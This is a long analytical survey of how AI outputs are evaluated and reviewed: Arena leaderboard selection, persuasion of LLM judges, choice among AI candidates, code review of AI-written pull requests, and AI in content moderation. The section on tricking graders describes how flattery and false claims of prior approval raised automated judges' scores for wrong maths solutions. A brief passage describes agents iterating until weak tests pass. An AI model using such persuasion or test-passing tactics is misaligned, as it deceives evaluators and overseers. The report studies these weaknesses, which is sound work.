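Collecting new votes doesn't remove differences that voters consistently respond to. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is somewhat larger than luck would usually produce, so voters may really have preferred the higher-scoring version. Arena argued that any substantial gain must come from real improvement and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is true to the extent that voters can recognize a better answer. If a version wins because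 it flatters people or sounds confident, it will keep winning however many votes the site collects.

The evidence that companies adapt models to voters' tastes is indirect. Singh and colleagues trained models on data with different shares of Arena conversations. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. But as Arena pointed out, ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as its judge. The trained models may also have become better at answering the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, which isn't the same as learning to please them. To separate taste from quality, experts would need enough time to check the answers from both the winning and losing versions.

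Publishing every version's score would at least show how many attempts it took to get a result. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena didn't address this in its first reply. He argued that the discarded scores would help people see how well companies are doing at building useful models.

### Persuading a machine to mark up wrong mathematics

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether wording alone can sway a judge. They had GPT-4o write deliberately incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, then added irrelevant persuasive sentences. Some claimed that an expert had validated the solution, while others flattered the judge or asked for sympathy. Fourteen language models scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

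All 14 judges gave some wrong solutions higher scores when they contained persuasive sentences. The strongest technique was to tell the judge that it had approved similar reasoning before. In the largest case, this raised the average score GPT-3.5-turbo gave on a set of competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19 (8%). Most increases were much smaller, and appeals to pity lowered scores more often than they raised them. Still, a tenth of a point can decide which candidate best-of-*N* selects when the leading scores are almost equal. The scores before persuasion are arguably more worrying, since judges often gave these wrong solutions more than 3.5 out of 5, though a mostly sound solution may deserve partial credit.

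The experiment tested only automated judges. A human marker might well become suspicious of a solution that praised the marker's expertise, and some of the sentences addressed the judge as a model. The students who gave up correct answers after talking to an advisor that was wrong are better evidence about people. They heard arguments about the question itself, which probably sway a person more than a compliment does.

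### Do people choose worse when they have more to choose from?

No study seems to have randomly varied the number of AI-generated candidates and measured the true quality of the ones people picked. In the closest study, *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025), 156 students tried to choose the best AI-generated drone design from sets of 2, 8 and 16. A simulator and a ranking formula determined the right answer. When participants saw only performance data, 155 found the best of two designs and 66 found the best of 16.

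That drop doesn't show that more options led to worse choices. Someone choosing at random would be right half the time with two designs and 6% of the time with 16. The second-best of 16 designs may also be better than the best of two. Each number of options was also used with a different design problem, and the one with 16 options may have been harder.

The drone study shows how appearance can affect selection. When the researchers added pictures to the data for two designs, 55 of the 155 participants switched from the better but odd-looking drone to the more conventional one. Some may have had good reasons that the simulator didn't account for, such as ease of maintenance.

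*Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) found that people were most satisfied when choosing from about 12 options, but that doesn't show how accurately they chose. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that language models identified a verified piece of work less often among four to seven flawed alternatives than when comparing it with just one. Some of that drop would occur by chance, because a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more options, and again the judges weren't people.

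There is also good evidence that a larger pool can help. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 teams of three a product-design task. Teams that could use a language model while collecting ideas had about 20 distinct ideas to choose from, compared with about 4 for teams without AI. They narrowed these down to fewer than three proposals, which experts rated 0.83 standard deviations higher for creativity than those from teams without AI. Teams that got the model only after they had finished collecting ideas submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no detectable gain in creativity. When ten language models judged the same work, their ratings reflected the benefit of having AI but not the disadvantage of getting it late.

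Huang and colleagues varied when teams had access to AI, so the ideas of teams with early access differed in origin as well as number. A direct experiment would draw sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates at random from the same pool and randomly assign people to them. Each problem would appear with every set size. Experts or exhaustive tests would determine each candidate's quality in advance. The main result would be the quality of the candidate each person picked.

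The experiment would also need to vary time. Some people would get a fixed total time however many candidates they saw, and others a fixed time per candidate. If quality fell only for people with a fixed total, the problem would be a shortage of attention. If it also fell for people with enough time for each candidate, they would be overrating some bad candidates even after careful review, like a reward model that fails on the candidates it scores highest. Comparing candidates from a model before and after training on approval would show whether that training makes the overrating worse.

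Such an experiment wouldn't need many people. Researchers would need about 110 independent picks at each pool size to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one between 15 and 100 candidates in the earlier example with fixed review time. Most of the work would be establishing the true quality of every candidate in the pool.

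## Code review since AI began writing most of the code

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like that on code review, but software projects keep detailed records of it. Researchers with access can see how many pull requests arrived, who reviewed them and whether a later change undid them. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so it matters a great deal how well people check it.

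### What review is for

Most software teams ask a second person to approve a pull request before it becomes part of the program. Review is meant to catch defects. It also spreads understanding, because the reviewer learns what the change does and can repair it when the author is away. In 2013, reviewers told Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird that understanding the change was their main difficulty. A year later, Shane McIntosh and colleagues found that participation in review helped predict how many defects turned up after release.

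AI makes the second purpose more important. People usually understand code they write by hand, but if an AI wrote the code and the author only skimmed it, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." If the reviewer skims the change too, nobody understands the new code, even if it works.

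### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of review under this pressure. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit what engineers could spend on AI tools.

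The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company was labeling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46%. The rest of the increase was a company-wide trend that this method can't attribute to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

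The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

He et al. call a review substantive if it includes at least one comment written by a person. The share of pull requests with a substantive human review also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share with *silent approvals*, in which a person approves without writing anything, stayed at around half. But the total number of pull requests grew. For every 100 the company used to handle, it now had 310, which would divide roughly as follows.

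| | Of 100 pull requests before | Of 310 pull requests after |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of reviewers grew almost as much. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Nearly nine in ten of the additional pull requests went through without a written comment from anyone. Some reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing to say, but the records don't show how long they spent.

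Careful review also took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a substantive review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at around 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. But across all merged pull requests, delays eased in 2026 because the company was sending a smaller share of them through substantive review. Late in the period, it also began to merge some after an AI review and an automatic approval. Like the overloaded reviewer in the earlier example, the company reviewed some candidates carefully and accepted many others without doing so, though here an AI tool checked most of those.

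People reviewed AI-authored pull requests at least as thoroughly as others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes a study by Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and counted 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

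### What reverts and quick fixes can miss

He and colleagues found no sign that developers were undoing more changes or rushing out more repairs, as they probably would be if much more bad code were getting through. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. AI-authored pull requests preceded a bug fix by the same author about five percentage points more often than other pull requests did, but they also preceded a new feature about five points more often, so their authors seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage.

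Part of the difficulty is that most pull requests never received a substantive review in the first place. Suppose 2% of changes contain a defect bad enough to revert, a substantive review catches half of these, and a silent approval catches none. If 39% of changes receive a substantive review, about 16 bad changes in every 1,000 get through, and if only 21% do, about 18 get through. Such a small rise in the revert rate would be hard to notice, especially if AI reviewers caught some of the difference. But because the company merges so many more changes, about 3.4 times as many bad ones would get through in total.

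The data may also end too soon. The steepest rise in AI-authored pull requests came after November 2025, and the study stops in April 2026. People revert only what they notice, so these figures wouldn't include a security hole that nobody has found yet or a clumsy design that makes the next two years of changes harder. Developers with AI tools may also now find it easier to repair a faulty change than to revert it.

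The quick-fix measure is also imprecise. For about 45% of merged pull requests, the author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, whether or not the two were related. The researchers didn't have file-level data, so they counted fixes to unrelated code and missed repairs by colleagues. They also compared AI-authored pull requests with others from the same month, which wouldn't show whether reviewers had become less careful with both.

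The researchers estimate that developers using AI at April 2026 levels opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. The data doesn't show whether they were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones. AI tools also write more regular titles, which makes bug fixes easier for researchers to recognize.

Researchers can also look for slow damage by tracking how soon developers change AI-written code after merging it. GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work, suggested early on that developers revise AI-assisted code more often. A vendor's figures on total churn justify further study but aren't conclusive. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a more careful study, followed 854,139 lines in 215 open-source repositories. Code from human-supervised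 AI tools, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to go unmodified for longer than human-written code.

When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified code from Devin, an autonomous agent, sooner than human code. Only three did when the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. Xia and Miller had earlier reported that AI code needs more corrective work, but in the new data that result depended on how the researchers decided which modifications were corrections. Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality, because developers may leave code alone either because it works well or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

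### Open-source AI projects

At the customer-support company, managers were pushing for more output. Bodkin and colleagues studied a much wider range of projects, in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI-written changes by traces such as the note that some coding tools add to a commit. By the spring of 2026, they detected AI in 17% of pull requests. Many tools leave no trace, so the true share is higher, and the changes without detected AI include some that AI wrote.

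People were less likely to review the detected AI changes than other changes. The gap was 8.1 percentage points in the median month and ranged from 1 to 18. It disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. In June 2026, weighting by pull requests gave review rates of 71% for AI changes and 79% for other changes, while weighting by contributors gave 78% for both. The gap therefore seems to come from repositories that merge many AI changes per contributor and review relatively few of them. It doesn't mean that the typical developer's project has a lower standard for AI code.

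The biggest difference was between ordinary accounts and bulk accounts, the 42 that had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter of the study. Bulk accounts produced about 5% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15% in the spring of 2026. People reviewed about half of the bulk accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but only 20% in June 2026. The decline was smaller in repositories that were active throughout, where the median for the later period was about 40%.

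These accounts explain almost the whole fall in coverage. In the combined monthly figures, people reviewed 76% of all merged pull requests in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. When the bulk accounts are excluded, the share is 77% in both periods. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone and didn't examine what they submitted or whether AI wrote it. If the submissions were mostly routine updates, skipping review may have done little harm.

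Comments per line fell much more than coverage did. Reviewers wrote about 4.0 comments per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026 they wrote 1.8 on changes without detected AI and 1.4 on changes with it. The monthly figures show that changes also got much longer, so the drop does not necessarily mean that reviewers were paying less than half as much attention.

| Average for human-reviewed pull requests | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
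|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter both with and without detected AI. The rest of the decline comes from the extra lines. Reviewers may be reading those lines less carefully, as they did earlier with files in larger pull requests. Or many of the lines may be in automatically generated files that nobody would read closely. The line counts include such files, so they don't distinguish between the two explanations.

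Projects that merge some pull requests without review may be saving their reviewers for changes that seem risky. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at such projects and found that 69% of coding agents' pull requests for changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% for refactoring, which reorganizes code without altering what it does, and 25% for bug fixes. For pull requests from people, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type of change.

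It's risky to leave tests unreviewed if the project relies on them to check later changes. A badly written test can't break the program by itself, but it can let many faulty changes through. An agent that writes one fix after another until something passes would be especially likely to produce a faulty change that the test misses.

### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Projects still reject many agent-written changes. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) collected 9,799 pull requests from five coding agents, each with at least one human comment and from a repository with at least 500 stars (GitHub bookmarks). The projects rejected 37% of them.

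The researchers read 353 of the rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent, such as code that didn't pass the tests, in only 36%. Another 31% were rejected for reasons to do with the project's workflow, such as when somebody had already made the same change or the pull request had been left inactive. The remaining 33% had no visible reason. If the sample is representative, projects rejected between 13% and 25% of all these pull requests because the agent's work was faulty, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were for that reason. Using the 37% rejection rate to estimate the base rate of good candidates would therefore make the agents look considerably worse than they were.

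The merged pull requests are harder to interpret, because a merge without revisions could mean that the code was good or that nobody reviewed it closely. In 79% of the 364 that the researchers read, nobody visibly asked for a revision or made one. In 15%, a reviewer asked the agent for changes or made them. That happened with 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot but only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex may have written better code, its pull requests may have gone mostly to projects that review lightly, or developers may have corrected its work before opening the pull requests.

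### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any other pull request. The patches were for real problems from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Iyengar also used. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

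The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They would have merged only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled the AI results to match. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't properly solve the problem, and others broke something else in the program. Many worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. By the maintainers' standard, the tests had a high true acceptance rate but a precision of only about half, so approving every patch that passed would let through many that these maintainers would have sent back.

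The share is probably lower for current models, since the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. METR warns that its results don't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback from a reviewer, whereas a human contributor usually gets several rounds. Some of the style problems would have been easy to fix.

The 68% figure means that maintainers would have sent back nearly a third of the patches their own projects had once accepted, although they rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being ready. Standards may have risen since, but much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. Some skipped reviews would therefore have warned of a real fault, while others would only have given one maintainer's preferences.

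### From written code to released software

A project can also lose the benefit of faster coding if the code doesn't reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. Taking all generations of tools together, AI increased commits, the sets of changes developers save as they work, by about 180%. It increased releases, the versions projects publish for users, by only about 30%.

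These two numbers don't cover quite the same tools. The 180% increase in commits includes autonomous agents, which work on a task without supervision, but the study has no estimate of their effect on releases. Without agents, commits increase by about 140%, which still leaves a large gap. The separate estimates for the two older kinds of tool show where the gap arises.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
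|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to human bottlenecks. They fitted a model of software production in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. The best fit had an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means more code from one stage is a poor replacement for human work at the next. If the human work stays the same, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only a finite amount. They calibrated the model only on the figures for autocomplete and describe it as highly stylized.

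Most of this shrinkage happens before a reviewer sees the code, although it is often taken as evidence that review is the bottleneck. For interactive agents, a 741% increase in lines shrinks to 65% by the time developers open a pull request, and this may be because AI tools write longer code for the same job. Only the drop from 65% to 20% at release could be due to review, and testing and planning also happen between those stages. A project that publishes a new version every month might also put more into each version without publishing more often. With autocomplete, the increase hardly dropped after the pull request stage.

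Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in the three months after launch didn't rise on any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. In either case, review didn't prevent a large increase in published apps that few people use.

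### Was review degraded, or was much of it dispensable?

These projects arguably gave up mostly reviews that weren't achieving much. At He's company, half of all pull requests got only a silent approval even before AI wrote much of the code. Doubts about whether review catches bugs also predate AI coding tools. Jacek Czerwonka, Michaela Greiler and Jack Tilford published *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* in 2015. Review also takes time. At Google, a change's author spends an average of about an hour of active work on it between sending it for review and submitting it, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026).

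Developers also filter AI code before a colleague sees it. Bhati cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 sessions with coding agents in which only 44% of the code the agents produced ended up in a commit. The total amount of careful review at He's company also grew, since people commented on two-thirds more pull requests than before.

Several findings support the case that review got worse. The maintainers in METR's study found real faults in code that had passed its tests, and a busy colleague who approved the code without comment probably wouldn't have caught all of them. Each reviewer at He's company had twice as many pull requests, and the typical one was longer, so reviewers must have spent less time per line unless they spent far more of their day on review. Most reviewers could also see an AI tool's verdict, and experiments on automation bias suggest that some would have relied on it too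 much. Google's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, which Bhati also cites, linked AI use to faster but less stable software delivery, though this is only a correlation and Google sells AI coding tools.

The disagreement is about what careful review would have found in changes that were merged without it. None of these studies went back to check. A company could do so by asking engineers to review a random sample of those changes carefully, without telling them that the code was already in use. If 300 such changes contained no serious defect, then very likely fewer than 1% of all such changes would have one. The engineers would miss some defects, so the company would need to plant a few known ones to estimate what share they miss.

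Much of the lost human review was probably unnecessary for preventing immediate breakage. Reverts didn't rise even though human review coverage fell by 21 percentage points, and open-source projects seem to be choosing fairly sensibly what to skip. This conclusion is weaker for rare and serious faults such as security holes, which can stay hidden for years and would hardly affect the revert rate.

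The loss of understanding is a more serious concern, because an AI reviewer can catch a bug without any person learning how the code works. Developers may also be learning less from writing code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging. If developers understand less of what they submit and their colleagues read less of it, a team could stop understanding its own software even if it never has to revert a change. AI can explain unfamiliar code on request, so this may matter less than it once would have, but someone still has to be able to tell when the explanation is wrong.

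## Content moderation, where machines filter first

A code change usually waits until somebody approves it, explicitly or silently. A social media post normally appears as soon as its author submits it, and it stays up unless software or a *moderator*, a person who enforces the platform's rules, takes it down. When moderators fall behind, bad posts therefore stay up and more people see them, whereas a backlog in code review may delay good work.

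### One post from upload to appeal

Suppose someone uploads a video that mocks a neighbor's religion. The platform first compares it with a list of *hashes*, digital fingerprints of files that people have already judged to break the rules. If nothing matches, a classifier estimates how likely the video is to break each rule. Software in a typical system removes the video if the estimate is above a high threshold and queues it for human review if the estimate falls between that threshold and a lower one. If the estimate is below the lower threshold, a moderator sees the video only if a user reports it.

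Software then ranks the queue, for example by how serious the suspected violation is and how many people are likely to see the post. A moderator decides whether to remove each post. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the platform to give the author a reason for any restriction. The author can appeal to the platform, and the dispute can go to an independent body outside the courts.

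Software has dealt with the most obvious violations and left most harmless posts alone, so moderators' queues are full of things like sarcasm, news footage and insults quoted by people objecting to them.

### Ten million posts a day

Suppose users publish 10 million posts in a day and 0.1% of them break the rules. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the posts that follow the rules. That makes 58,950 flags, of which only 15% are correct because so few posts break the rules. Checking them at one minute each takes about 980 hours, or a day's work for 164 moderators who each spend six hours on decisions.

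Now suppose the platform automatically removes the posts that the classifier is surest about.

| | Break the rules | Harmless | Share that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,950 | 15% |
| Removed automatically | 6,000 | 300 | 95% |
| Left for moderators | 3,000 | 49,650 | 6% |
| Never flagged | 1,000 | 9,940,050 | 0.01% |

Software now handles two-thirds of the violations it detects, but this saves only 11% of the review time, because most of that time goes on harmless posts. If moderators judge 90% of the remaining posts correctly, they remove 2,700 that break the rules and 4,965 that don't. Only 35% of their removals are right, compared with 95% of the software's, but the software removed the easy cases, so the gap doesn't show that it has better judgment. Moderators may also miss more than 10% of the remaining violations,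 because people tend to miss more when targets are rare.

With only 300 hours, moderators could read 18,000 of the 52,650 posts in their queue. In random order, they would reach about 1,030 of the 3,000 violations. If a ranking put 2,000 violations among the first 18,000 posts, they would reach nearly twice as many in the same time.

The example leaves out authors who adapt. A spammer only wants the post to get through, whereas someone who submits a code change usually wants it to work. If each reworded version of a banned advert had an independent 10% chance of escaping the classifier, ten versions would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Real versions tend to fail together, which lowers that chance, but AI makes it easy to write very different ones. Moderators also spend time on the versions that the classifier flags but doesn't remove.

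### What platforms report

The DSA requires platforms to report each restriction to a public database. They reported 3.8 billion in the six months to early September 2026, and 43% of those were fully automated decisions, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. That percentage is a poor measure of automation on social media, because product removals by a few marketplaces dominate the total. Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*.

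*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million records of moderation decisions from eight platforms for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports, which had to follow a common format for the first time. TikTok recorded 91% of its decisions as fully automated, and Pinterest recorded 99% as partly automated. X recorded almost none as automated, yet it acted on practically all the posts it moderated on the day they appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but recorded no decisions as fully automated.

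YouTube reported making about 30 million removals and other restrictions on its own initiative for violations of its terms, excluding adverts, but the database has only 170,000.

The platforms also have to report how accurate their automated systems are. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. Platforms use "precision" for the share of flagged posts that break the rules. *Flag precision* is a clearer name, because the measure describes the posts they reject, not the ones they accept.

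If all three figures come from one set of test posts, it's possible to work out what share of that set broke the rules:

1 − accuracy = share breaking the rules × (1 − recall + recall × (1 − flag precision) / flag precision).

The first part inside the brackets counts missed violations and the second counts wrong flags. The last column below shows the formula's results for the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, some of which are approximate because of rounding.

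| | Accuracy | Flag precision | Recall | Implied share of test posts breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | below 2% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
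| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same posts, because if they did, more than 100% of those posts would have to break the rules. TikTok, X and Pinterest seem to have tested their systems mostly on posts that broke the rules, whereas most posts users upload don't. Based on these figures, X's system wrongly flags about 0.6% of harmless posts. If it wrongly flagged harmless posts at that rate among the 10 million posts in the example, 14% of its flags would be correct, instead of 99.8%.

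Accuracy is even less useful when violations are rare. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its system misses nearly half of the violations. In the example, software that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of posts correctly.

These reports also make it hard to tell whether a platform has enough moderators who understand a given language. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, listed all its moderators as proficient in English, but only 4% of them work exclusively in it. Platforms can count a moderator once for every language they know, and some of Meta's Spanish and Portuguese speakers also review posts from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without a language and didn't explain what that meant. Only Facebook and Instagram gave the accuracy of their automated systems in all 24 official EU languages, so on most platforms a classifier could do badly in Maltese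 without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Why reversed appeals don't give the error rate

Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them since the DSA took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This rate can't be extended to all their decisions, because users appealed only about one in a hundred, if the database's recent volume is typical, and people who appeal are more likely to have a good case.

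Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 30% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the rest, for a total of 750 appeals. A second reviewer who is right 90% of the time reverses 315 of them, or 42%. If users appealed all 10,000 removals, the same reviewer would reverse 18%, even though the platform's error rate would still be 10%.

Reversal rates also leave out most of the violations that stay up. The people who post them have no reason to complain, and other users may never see them or may not bother to report them.

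Independent bodies overturn a larger share of the decisions they review than the platforms do. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them (Euronews, 2026).

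These bodies sometimes rule without seeing the post. According to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, more than three-quarters of the Appeals Centre's decisions up to August 2025 went against the platform, but that includes cases the user won by default because the platform never sent the content. In the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, the Appeals Centre still doesn't get what it needs to review the platform's decision.

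To measure the error rate, a platform would have to take random samples of the posts it removed and those it left up, and have people judge them again without knowing the first decision.

### How accurate are moderators?

A second judgment isn't necessarily the right one. People often disagree about whether a joke is hateful, but not about whether a program crashed. In 2016 Björn Ross and colleagues asked people to label tweets about refugees as hate speech or not. Agreement was very low, and showing people a definition of hate speech didn't improve it. They weren't trained moderators, who work from much more detailed rules. But platforms write most of those rules themselves and can change them overnight. In the first half of 2025, 99% of the decisions enforced terms and conditions rather than the law.

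Published accuracy figures for trained moderators come mainly from companies and journalists. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that its reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. Casey Newton reported in *The Trauma Floor* (2019) that a contractor in Arizona had a target of 95% accuracy and was at about 92%. The contractor measured accuracy by having other employees check some of each moderator's decisions, so the 92% is how often the checkers agreed with the moderators.

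Moderators also work quickly. Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in 2022 that the target was about 50 seconds per item at Sama, a contractor whose staff in Kenya moderated Facebook posts. The one minute per post in the earlier example is therefore fairly generous. No public experiment seems to have measured how moderators' accuracy on real posts changes when they have more time.

The work can also harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Doctors later diagnosed more than 140 moderators in Kenya with post-traumatic stress disorder. Those moderators were suing Meta and Sama, so they may have been worse affected than their colleagues. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed a broader group and found that moderators who saw distressing material more often reported more distress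 and more symptoms of secondary trauma. The link was weaker among moderators with supportive colleagues. The survey can't rule out other causes, but its results are consistent with the material causing the harm.

Filtering affects how much of this material moderators see. In the earlier example, a moderator who read 400 random posts a day would find a violation about once every two and a half days. From the flagged queue, the same moderator would see about 61 violations a day. Automatic removal of the clearest cases would cut that to about 23, and might remove some of the worst. This reduction is one of the best arguments for letting software make more of the decisions.

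### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that one or two of every ten removals the previous month might have been mistakes. Meta would keep scanning for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, but would generally wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. It also raised the confidence threshold for its classifiers to remove a post, loosened its rules about immigration and gender, and ended its fact-checking program in the United States.

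Meta then reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Some of that drop would have happened even if Meta's judgment hadn't improved, because a company that removes fewer posts has fewer chances to remove the wrong ones. *WIRED* calculated that Meta's removals worldwide fell by about a third. If removals in the United States fell by the same amount, and 15% of them had been mistakes before, about 11% were mistakes afterwards, which would be a smaller improvement than the halving suggests.

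More harmful material also got through. Meta estimates how common it is by having people label a sample of what users view, so the estimate doesn't depend on what its classifiers flag. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These are small shares of a very large number of views, and one quarter is too short to distinguish the new policy's effect from ordinary variation.

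Even this comparison fails for hate speech, because posts that broke the rules in December 2024 but not in February 2025 dropped out of the count. The measured amount could fall while users saw more of the posts that the old rules banned. To measure the effect on users, someone would have to label samples from both periods under the same rules.

### Replacing moderators with AI

AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta planned for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. That figure refers to workload, not staff, though many staff did leave. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May, including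 some on teams that protect users from abuse, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. TikTok has also been cutting moderators in favor of AI, and some of them are contesting their dismissal, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. But several employees told *The Guardian* that the change had been a mess. Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) adds that employees thought the AI struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now had more trouble getting mistakes corrected.

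Both accounts could be accurate. An average can improve while results in less common languages get worse, and Meta's statement included no figures by language. The comparison between people and AI is also fair only if both judged the same posts, because human moderators usually get the harder ones.

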